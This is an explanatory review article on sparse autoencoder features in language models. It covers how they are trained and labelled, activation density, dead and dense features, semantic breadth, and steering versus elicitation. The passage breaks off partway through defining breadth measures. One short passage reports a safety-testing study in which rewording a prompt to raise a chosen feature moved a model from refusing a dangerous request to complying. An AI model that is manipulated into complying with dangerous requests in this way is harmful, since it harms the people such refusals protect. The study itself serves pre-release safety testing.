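# Properties of sparse autoencoder features and what they mean for steering language models

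## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it can be activated

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each of the larger model's internal states as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which can contain thousands or millions. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature (some papers say "latent") and ideally stands for one pattern or concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in computer code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what neural networks do by analyzing their internal computations.

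Features differ in how often they fire, how wide a range of words and meanings activates them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. These differences may matter for finding text that activates a chosen feature and for steering the model by forcing that feature on.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words and word fragments. A language model takes a string of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by picking one, appending it to the string and repeating the process.

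A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26. At every layer, each token has its own activation vector, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the list is 4,096 numbers long. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes these vectors as a stream that runs through the whole network, with each block reading the current value and writing to it. This is called the residual stream. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so there is a direct path from the first layer to the last. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A change to the stream at one layer therefore reaches every later layer, which makes the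 stream a natural place to intervene.

Whether a feature fires on a token depends only on that token and the text before it, because information moves only forwards along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model has the same vector at the token "bar" in both sentences, because the words that would settle its meaning come later. Anything computed from that vector, including feature activations, is therefore also the same in both.

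### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

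The usual explanation is superposition. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that overlapping directions interfere with each other, but that the model can still benefit if only a few concepts are present at once. If this is right, the meaningful units are directions, each a combination of many neurons, and it may be possible to recover them by searching for a dictionary in which a few entries are enough to rebuild any given vector. An early demonstration, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

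Superposition is still a hypothesis, and its simplest form has known counterexamples. But SAE features are not simply individual neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and compared a random subset of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

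An SAE takes one activation vector $x$, from one token at one layer. Call the length of the vector $n$ and the number of features $M$, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The encoder turns the vector into $M$ activations, one for each feature:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder tries to rebuild the vector from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

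Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is its decoder direction. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. Training adjusts them to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread each vector over a large part of the dictionary, and nothing in training would push each entry toward a particular meaning. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations as $S$ (the L1 penalty). Some later ones use the number of nonzero activations. The average of this number over tokens is called L0 and is the standard measure of how sparse an SAE is. In the SAEs of Templeton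 and colleagues, the largest of which had about 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

An SAE could halve its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Most designs prevent this by fixing each $d_i$ at length one or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its $d_i$. When $d_i$ has length one, it specifies only the feature's direction, so $f_i(x)$ is the feature's full strength.

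The function $\sigma$ determines which features are active. ReLU, the oldest choice, sets negative values to zero and keeps positive values unchanged. JumpReLU uses a learned positive threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.

The choice of activation function affects which features count as active. An encoder often produces a small positive value for a feature whose concept is absent, and ReLU counts this as activity. Lowering the offset removes these false positives, but it also subtracts the same amount from every genuine activation. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs to avoid this, since its threshold removes weak values and leaves strong ones unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024)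 adopted TopK, which needs no sparsity penalty because $k$ directly fixes the number of active features. However, a TopK feature can stay at zero on a text that fits its concept merely because $k$ other features had higher values.

No SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error term $e = x - \hat{x}$.

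A feature's encoder row determines when it fires and how strongly, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the vector when it fires. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) calls these the "encoder view" and "decoder view" of the feature. Cunningham and colleagues made the two identical because they expected the direction that detects a concept to also be the one that defines it. Most later SAEs initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder, then let the two diverge during training. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the decoder direction represents the concept better, because an encoder row may also contain whatever helps distinguish the concept from similar ones. The distinction matters in practice because, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, the features that best track a model's input are seldom the ones that best change its output.

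### How researchers interpret a feature

Training produces numbered features without names. The most common way to interpret a feature is to run a large corpus through the model and collect the passages that activate it most strongly, called its maximum activating examples. Templeton and colleagues looked at the top 20 passages for each feature and also sampled weaker ones. For one feature, the strongest passages were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while the weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The corpus limits what these examples can reveal. Their corpus contained none of the dialogue used to fine-tune Claude, so a feature specific to dialogue might be hard to recognise.

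Nobody can read passages for millions of features, so language models write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives a model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and the model returns a short description. Another model then has to use the description to distinguish passages that activate the feature from those that do not. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the labelling model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not.

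The labels are hypotheses, and some are poor. Paulo and colleagues found that a label written only from a feature's top examples tends to describe those examples well but miss much of the rest, while a label written from examples at every strength can be too vague to be useful. Excerpts of 32 tokens also work better for features that fire on a word than for features that stay active over a page. The scores can be misleading too. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" fits this feature badly, but it gets a high score under an earlier method that hardly penalises labels for being too broad.

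Examples and labels of this kind describe the encoder half. For the decoder half there is the logit lens. In its last step a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit). The logit lens applies that step early, to a vector from the middle of the network. Arad and colleagues apply it to a decoder direction:

$$\ell(d_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

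where LN is the model's final rescaling of the vector. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the feature would favour if its direction went straight to the output. For one feature at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the top five were all variants of "hair". The calculation skips every layer in between, which might have transformed the direction into something else, and it has a reputation for giving unreadable results early in a network. Arad and colleagues nevertheless found many features with coherent token lists as early as the first two layers.

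The public website Neuronpedia shows these views together. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) reproduces the site's display for a feature related to food. The display includes a passage on cooked starch with the activating tokens highlighted, a histogram of activation strengths, and the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest, with "consumer", "food" and "products" near the top. Many studies take their activation records and labels directly from Neuronpedia.

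### Two ways to activate a feature

Elicitation means activating a feature by choosing the model's input text. The model runs as usual, and the encoder computes the feature's activation on that text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) sets the task of rewriting text so that a given feature activates as strongly as possible while the text stays fluent.

Steering means reaching into the model and changing the activation vector itself. The simplest form adds a multiple of the decoder direction:

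$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The other common form clamps the feature, that is, fixes its activation at a chosen value $c$. Templeton and colleagues encode the vector, replace $f_i(x)$ by $c$, decode, and add the error term $e$ back unchanged. All the other features, the offset and the error then cancel out, which leaves

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Clamping the feature at $c$ has the same effect as adding $c\,d_i$ where the feature was inactive. Where it was already active, clamping replaces the existing value with $c$, while adding $c\,d_i$ adds to it.

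The steering coefficient, written $\alpha$ or $c$, sets the strength of the intervention. Its units vary from paper to paper, so the same coefficient in two studies is not directly comparable. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the training data. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at raw values between 100 and 575. Arad and colleagues multiply their factor by the highest activation they record while the prompt runs through the model. Arad and colleagues' equation also leaves out the error term, so the vector loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, in addition to undergoing the intended change.

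A toy model shows how the two methods differ. Its residual stream has three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and its SAE has three features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, San Francisco and tourism. A real dictionary has more features than dimensions, but using three keeps the arithmetic short. The decoder directions are $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ for the bridge, $(0, 1, 0)$ for San Francisco and $(0, 0, 1)$ for tourism. The encoder computes the bridge feature as $1.25x_1$, San Francisco as $x_2 - 0.75x_1$ and tourism as $x_3$, and sets anything below a threshold of 0.5 to zero. The bridge feature's encoder therefore uses only $x_1$, but its decoder writes to both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

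Suppose the text is "We met in San Francisco" and the vector at the last token is $(0, 2, 0.2)$. The San Francisco feature is active at 2. The tourism feature comes out at 0.2, which is below the threshold and so counts as zero. Someone who wants the bridge feature at 4 can look for text that produces this value, such as "We queued for photos at the Golden Gate Bridge", on which the model might compute $(3.2, 3.4, 1.5)$. Or they can keep the original text and clamp the feature at 4, which adds $4 \times (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (3.2, 2.4, 0)$ to the vector.

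| | Activation vector | Bridge | San Francisco | Tourism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | (0, 2, 0.2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New text (elicitation) | (3.2, 3.4, 1.5) | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Original text, bridge clamped at 4 (steering) | (3.2, 4.4, 0.2) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The bridge feature reaches 4 both times, but the model ends up in two different states. The new text moved the vector by $(3.2, 1.4, 1.3)$, which is not a multiple of any one decoder direction, and all three activations changed. Steering moved the vector only along the bridge direction. In a full-sized SAE, decoder directions overlap, so running the encoder again on the steered vector may well show changes in some other features' activations. The initial edit is still exactly a move along one direction at one layer, but later layers process the altered vector and spread the change further.

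Elicitation also changes the activations in the layers below the SAE, because the model processes different tokens, while steering leaves those activations unchanged for a given text. A text usually activates a feature on only some tokens, but Templeton and colleagues clamp it on every token.

This difference may explain why Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside the range it reached on the training data before anything interesting happened. They typically worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum; at 100 times, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely. They suspect that the extra strength is necessary because they push one feature alone, whereas in ordinary text it would fire together with several related ones. If so, strong steering puts the model in a state that no text would produce, and its behaviour may not match its behaviour when the concept comes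 up naturally.

### What each method is for

People who want to know which situations activate a feature need text that activates it. Graham and colleagues approach this problem from safety testing, which aims to discover before release which contexts lead a model to misbehave. In their example, rewording a prompt raises a chosen feature's activation and moves the model from refusing a dangerous request to complying with it. They want the text to be fluent because fluent text is more likely to appear in real use and reveals more about what activates the feature than a string of unrelated tokens would.

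Steering directly tests what a feature causes, which text cannot establish. Rewriting a prompt changes many features at once, so any of them might be responsible for a change in the model's behaviour. Maximum activating examples don't show what a feature causes either because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function at all.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* studied a "code error" feature first by checking which text activated it and then by steering with it. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the feature was clamped at three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have given without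 the bug. The steering experiments were needed to show that the feature affects how the model handles errors as well as detecting them. Similarly, when the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. These cases were hand-picked, so they are little evidence of how often an ordinary feature's effects match the text that activates it.

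### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Claude is proprietary, so most outside researchers work with two public collections of SAEs. Using these collections saves them the expense of training an SAE on every layer of a model.

Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, on every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model (2B means about 2 billion parameters). All of them use JumpReLU, and their dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million features. The collection includes several SAEs with different L0 for each location in the model, so a feature number identifies a feature only when given with the model, layer, dictionary size and L0.

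Llama Scope, from a group led by researchers at Fudan University, is a set of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. He et al. trained them at four positions in each of the model's 32 layers and at two dictionary sizes, roughly 32,000 and 128,000 features. A quarter of them are actually transcoders, which predict a sublayer's output from its input. All were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU with a fixed threshold. In the finished SAEs, the number of active features is therefore no longer fixed, and whether one feature fires doesn't depend on how strongly the others do.

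Both collections cover mainly base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The main exception is a small set of Gemma Scope SAEs for three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

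## Activation density: how often a feature fires

A feature's activation density is the share of tokens in a corpus on which the feature is active. For a corpus of $N$ tokens with activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, feature $i$ has density

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A density of 0.1% means that the feature fires on one token in a thousand. Many papers call the same quantity firing frequency.

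A feature's density also depends on the corpus. Anthropic's early SAE for a one-layer model has a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, so the feature's density on that corpus is at most about 0.16%. On an archive of Arabic newspapers, the same feature could be active on a large share of tokens.

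A feature's measured density also depends on the length of the texts. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a group of features in Llama 3.1 that fire almost only on the marker at the start of a text. Such a feature has a density of 0.1% in 1,000-token texts and 1% in 100-token texts.

Density also depends on the activation function. Raising a JumpReLU feature's threshold lowers its density, and under TopK a feature's density also depends on how strongly other features fire. The two densest features in the GPT-2 SAEs of Gao and colleagues track position in the text. One fires more as the text goes on (on about 40% of tokens overall) and the other fires less (about 35%). Gao and colleagues think both would fire on more tokens if TopK didn't cut off their weaker activations, so the 40% partly reflects the choice of $k$.

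The same trained SAE can have different feature densities depending on its activation rule. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes running SAEs with TopK and then with a single constant threshold, chosen to keep the average number of active features at $k$. Reconstruction hardly changed, but the threshold preserves only the average, so a feature whose small activations often just make the top $k$ may fire less often with the threshold than with TopK.

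### Why densities add up to L0

Writing L0 out as an average over tokens and swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0] = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0] = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i$$

In an SAE with $M$ features, the feature densities sum to $L_0$, the average number of features active per token, so the mean density is $L_0/M$. An SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 80 has a mean density of about 0.49%. With 131,072 features and the same L0, the mean is about 0.06%. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens is therefore about 20 times as dense as the average feature in the smaller SAE and 164 times as dense in the larger one. If L0 stays the same, a fixed cut-off for calling features "dense" is further above the mean in a wider SAE.

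L0 fixes the mean and leaves the spread open. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a research update from Google DeepMind, point out that the usual L0 penalty has the same indifference. It costs the SAE no more to have a few features that fire constantly and many that hardly fire than to have them all fire equally often. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows how much the spread can vary:

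| SAE design | L0 | Features above 1% density | Features above 0.1% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard (ReLU with L1 penalty) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. The gated and standard SAEs have almost the same L0, but the gated one has about 14 times as many features with an activation density above 0.1%.

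### Density, strength and breadth

Density counts a weak activation the same as a strong one. For example, the third-densest feature in Gao and colleagues' SAEs is active on about 30% of tokens. Its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text and mostly far lower on later tokens. Its maximum activating examples would suggest a feature for first tokens, though nearly all its activations are on later ones. Weak activations may also mean something different from strong ones. Only 25% of the tokens on which Anthropic's Arabic feature is barely active are Arabic, compared with 98% of those on which its activation is above 5.

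Density is also different from semantic breadth, the range of words and meanings to which a feature responds. A feature that fires only on the word "the" would be narrow, but its density in English text would be several per cent, far above the average in either of the SAEs above. A beekeeping feature might fire on only one token in 100,000 but still be broader, since those tokens could include "hive", "smoker", "queen" and "varroa". The Arabic feature is a real example of a sparse but broad feature, since it rarely fires in the corpus but responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu on any subject.

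### Dead and very rare features

A dead feature never fires on any input. The reconstruction loss changes a feature's own weights only when the feature fires, so a dead feature's weights get no training signal. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares SAEs trained with identical settings on several kinds of model. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

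They traced most of these deaths to the model's average activation vector, $\mu$. Leaving out the offsets, the value that the encoder computes for a feature with encoder row $w$ has two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The mean activation $\mu$ contributes the same amount to a feature's pre-activation on every input. Suppose one coordinate of $x$ is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature whose initial weight on that coordinate is 0.01 starts with a constant of +10 and fires on every input. If the weight is −0.01, the constant is −10 and the feature never fires. Dead features can revive during training, either because competing features shrink or because the SAE's offset gradually learns $\mu$. Learning $\mu$ is very slow when it is large compared with the variation between tokens. On AlphaFold 3, subtracting $\mu$ from the activations cut the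 share of features that were dead before training from 98% to under 5%. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features for every language model they tried.

Dead features matter for steering because their decoder directions still exist. Anyone can add one to the activations, but no text corresponds to it.

Whether a feature looks dead depends on how many tokens researchers check. If a feature with density $\rho$ fires independently on each token, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is $(1-\rho)^N \approx e^{-N\rho}$. A feature with a density of $10^{-7}$ has a 90% chance of never firing in a million tokens, but would fire about ten times in 100 million. Real activations come in clusters, which makes rare features even easier to miss.

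Densities range over several orders of magnitude, so researchers usually plot them as a histogram with a logarithmic scale. One of the histograms in Anthropic's 2023 work has two peaks, near $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. Almost all the features around the $10^{-5}$ peak were interpretable, and almost none around the $10^{-7}$ peak were. Anthropic calls the group around $10^{-5}$ the "high density cluster", although its typical feature fires on only one token in 100,000. The two groups can overlap in SAEs with many features and a strong L1 penalty, but Anthropic could still separate them by plotting each feature's offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors along with its density.

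Anthropic thinks the very rare group is an artefact of SAE training, partly because more of its features stop firing altogether when training runs longer. But in a replication published with Anthropic's paper, more than half of the features were in the rare group, and their encoder rows nearly all pointed in the same direction, though their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of these features fired together. The same encoder direction appeared when the SAE was trained from a different random start, which suggests that it comes from the model. However, blocking that direction during training produced another rare group with a new shared direction. The model may therefore determine which direction the encoder rows share, but training seems to produce these rare features even when that direction is blocked.

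### Dense features

At the other extreme are features that fire on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, define a dense feature as one with a density above 10%. They mainly studied the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B, and their first finding was that dense features tend to come in antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features point in opposite directions. Since a feature's activation can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line. They measured this with the score

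$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder row and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If both are exactly opposite to those of another feature, the score is $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$. Two identical features would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most features with a density above 30% scored over 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

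To find out whether dense features come from the model or from SAE training, researchers ran a retraining experiment at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, as a control, dense features appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training did not eliminate dense features, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

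Sun and colleagues then sorted dense features into six classes, using an automatic test for each:

| Class | What the features track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context binding | A main topic of the current text | When steering changes the topic of a completion, the change goes the intended way over 75% of the time |
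| Entropy ("nullspace") | How uncertain the next-token prediction is, for at least some of them | Over 0.2 of the encoder row's norm in directions that barely affect the logits |
| Letters | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
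| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

The position features are the easiest to understand, because a model always needs information about its position in a sentence or text. The features that track paragraphs kept their pattern when the researchers inserted extra line breaks, so they seem to follow real paragraph structure.

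Context-binding features have no fixed meaning across texts. In one text, a pair of features at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma a passage of at least 400 tokens and steered its continuation toward one member of a pair. A language model then judged whether the continuation was more like phrases that activate one member or the other. It called the layer 12 pair's results unclear 4% of the time when the phrases came from the same passage, and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. The pair may work like a register that holds whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general meaning too abstract for them to recognise.

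The entropy features lie in directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output. Only 0.4% of the features at layer 25 qualified, but they made up 40% of the dense ones. Removing the direction of one pair of these features made the model's predictions more confident. Freezing the model's final rescaling step, which divides the vector by its size, removed most of the effect. This fits an indirect mechanism, in which a larger component in these directions causes the rescaling step to shrink the rest of the vector, flattening the prediction. Other features in the class had little effect on entropy.

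At the same layer, 114 features passed the letter test, but only 21 were dense. One fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens start with R. The principal-component class usually contained just one antipodal pair.

Dense features in the early layers mostly track position and part of speech, those in the middle layers track topics, and those in the final layers control the output. The share of features that are dense stays steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The subspace that dense features span also changes with depth. It is similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, and the last few layers differ from both groups.

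These classes cover less than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the features they classified may be combinations of the model's real directions, because features that are often active together can be mixed without harming reconstruction.

### Are dense features artefacts?

Smith and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to get rid of dense features. They added a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of density:

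$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i\left(1 + \frac{\rho_i}{\rho_0}\right)$$

The constant $\rho_0$ sets the density at which the extra penalty becomes important. If $\rho_0$ is 10%, the penalty is 1% larger than the plain L0 penalty for a feature with a density of 0.1%, and six times as large for a feature with a density of 50%. In SAEs with about 131,000 features for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the modified penalty removed most of the dense features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Denser features also tended to have lower automatic interpretability scores, regardless of the kind of SAE.

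This shows that an SAE can do without dense features, but not that they are artefacts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may just split each dense feature into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the method, objected that dense features might be the axes of a genuinely dense subspace, in which case splitting them would make the SAE represent the model less accurately. One of the researchers replied that this was plausible. Low interpretability scores don't show that dense features are artefacts either. The score tests whether a short description predicts where a feature fires, so a feature whose topic changes from text to text would score low even if the model uses it.

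Better evidence for the artefact view comes from training several SAEs on the same model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop version of the work by Sun and colleagues, notes that the dense subspace stays much the same across random starts, but the individual dense features change. Delisle and Tan found something similar for the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal does the most damage had no counterpart in a separate training run. Many were pieces of the first principal component, which each run had divided differently. Adding an L1 penalty raised the share with a counterpart from 6% to 95% and barely changed sparsity or reconstruction.

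Delisle and Tan ranked features by importance, not density, so their result applies only indirectly to dense features. The result is also weakest for the Gemma 2 models. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B contained two features closely aligned with the first principal component, and both appeared in every run, which is consistent with the pair of features that Sun and colleagues found.

However, their work exposes a limit of the retraining experiment. When Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component from the SAE's input, most of the important features became reproducible. The unstable features had been responding to something real in the activations but dividing it up arbitrarily. Similarly, dense features disappear when their subspace is removed, which shows that the subspace carries a dense signal but not that the model uses each dense feature as a unit. Most likely, the dense subspace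 belongs to the model, while many of the individual features in it depend on the SAE's training run. There is stronger evidence that the features that passed a causal test, such as the entropy pair, are real.

L0 also affects how interpretable dense features are. In a TopK SAE with $k = 100$, Anthropic found dozens of features that fired on more than one token in ten and were largely uninterpretable. The dense features looked much better at $k = 20$, and Anthropic advised making SAEs sparser. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with that advice. The paper trained SAEs on artificial data built from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. When L0 was set to 5, every learned feature mixed in parts of others that tended to occur with it, and the features that fired most often were the most affected. The mixed dictionary also reconstructed the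 data better than the correct one, with an error of 2.73 against 4.88, so training favours the mixture. For Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, the paper puts the best L0 at around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. A low L0 may therefore make dense features less common or easier to label while making the whole dictionary less accurate.

### What it means to turn on a dense feature

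A feature with a density of 0.1% normally fires on 1 token in 1,000, so clamping it on activates it at the other 999. This is a clear change from its normal state, although a feature that is on at every token is unusual. If L0 was too low in training, the feature's direction may also mix several concepts. Clamping a feature with a density of 60% only changes its strength on most tokens, and the result depends on how active it already was.

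Antipodal pairs make this worse. Suppose features A and B have exactly opposite encoder rows and exactly opposite decoder directions of length one, and ignore thresholds, offsets and all other features. If B is active at 3 on a token and A is inactive, the vector contains $3d_B = -3d_A$. Clamping A at 4 adds $4d_A$, which leaves $d_A$, so A is active at 1 instead of 4 if the encoder runs again. If A is already active at 3 on another token and B is inactive, the same clamp does bring A to 4. Sun and colleagues avoided this inconsistency by first removing both directions from the vector and then adding the one they wanted, at twice the strength it had reached earlier in the same text.

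For a dense feature, it therefore makes more sense to ask what happens when the vector moves along the pair's line, and from what starting point. The answer is fairly clear for letter features, since increasing the R feature should make tokens that start with R more likely. Moving along an entropy direction changes how confident the model is without favouring any particular subject. The effect of a context-binding feature can't be predicted in advance, because the same push could bring up casinos in one text and healthcare in another.

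## Semantic breadth: how wide a range of words and meanings a feature responds to

Most measures of semantic breadth capture only how varied the activating tokens are, because words are easier to count than meanings. Graham and colleagues call this vocabulary diversity, and they sorted about 200 features into three levels of it. A detector for the word "off" has low diversity, a feature for pronouns has medium diversity, and a feature for joyful moods has high diversity. Vocabulary diversity had the largest effect, of the properties they graded, on how strongly text could activate a feature.

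### Density, abstractness and polysemanticity

Density doesn't determine breadth, as the examples of "the" and Arabic script showed. Graham and colleagues' selection includes 22 features with high density and low diversity, and 13 with low density and high diversity. They picked features to fill every combination, so these counts don't measure how common each kind is.

Breadth is also different from abstractness, which is how much a feature depends on the text's meaning rather than its appearance. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describe a group of features in GPT-2 small that fire mostly on the word "how". Some respond to "how" in a question and others to "how" as a matter of degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". These features are very narrow, but the word alone isn't enough to tell which one will fire. A feature for German text is much broader because it fires on thousands of words,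 but spelling alone could be enough to identify most of them.

Abstractness needs its own measures. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) proposes one that doesn't rely on labels written by a language model and reports that it helps separate features driven by particular tokens from high-level ones. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens, counts a feature as high-level only if one concept explains at least six of its examples and no surface rule does.

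A polysemantic feature can respond to as wide a range of words as a broad one, but its meanings are unrelated, so no single description covers them all. It can be hard to judge whether a feature is polysemantic. For example, the context-binding features described by Sun and colleagues look polysemantic across many texts but may not be polysemantic within any single text.

A feature that fires on "follow", "follows", "followed" and "following" is narrow, but only if the measure treats the four as one word. A feature for expletives is broader because its words have different literal meanings and share only a function. Graham and colleagues give it a medium grade. A feature for German text responds to words with almost any meaning, but it isn't polysemantic, because "German" describes everything that activates it. A feature that fires on baking and on tax law is polysemantic unless someone finds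 a shared pattern, such as instructions with exact quantities. Calling a feature polysemantic therefore partly means that nobody has found a pattern that its activations share.

### Measuring breadth

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use two measures to find the narrowest features. Both start from a list of the $k = 20$ tokens that activate the feature most strongly. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations on the list, the gap ratio is

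$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the list that belongs to the most frequent word. If $t_j$ is the $j$-th token on the list,

$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{\#\{j \le k : t_j = t\}}{k}$$

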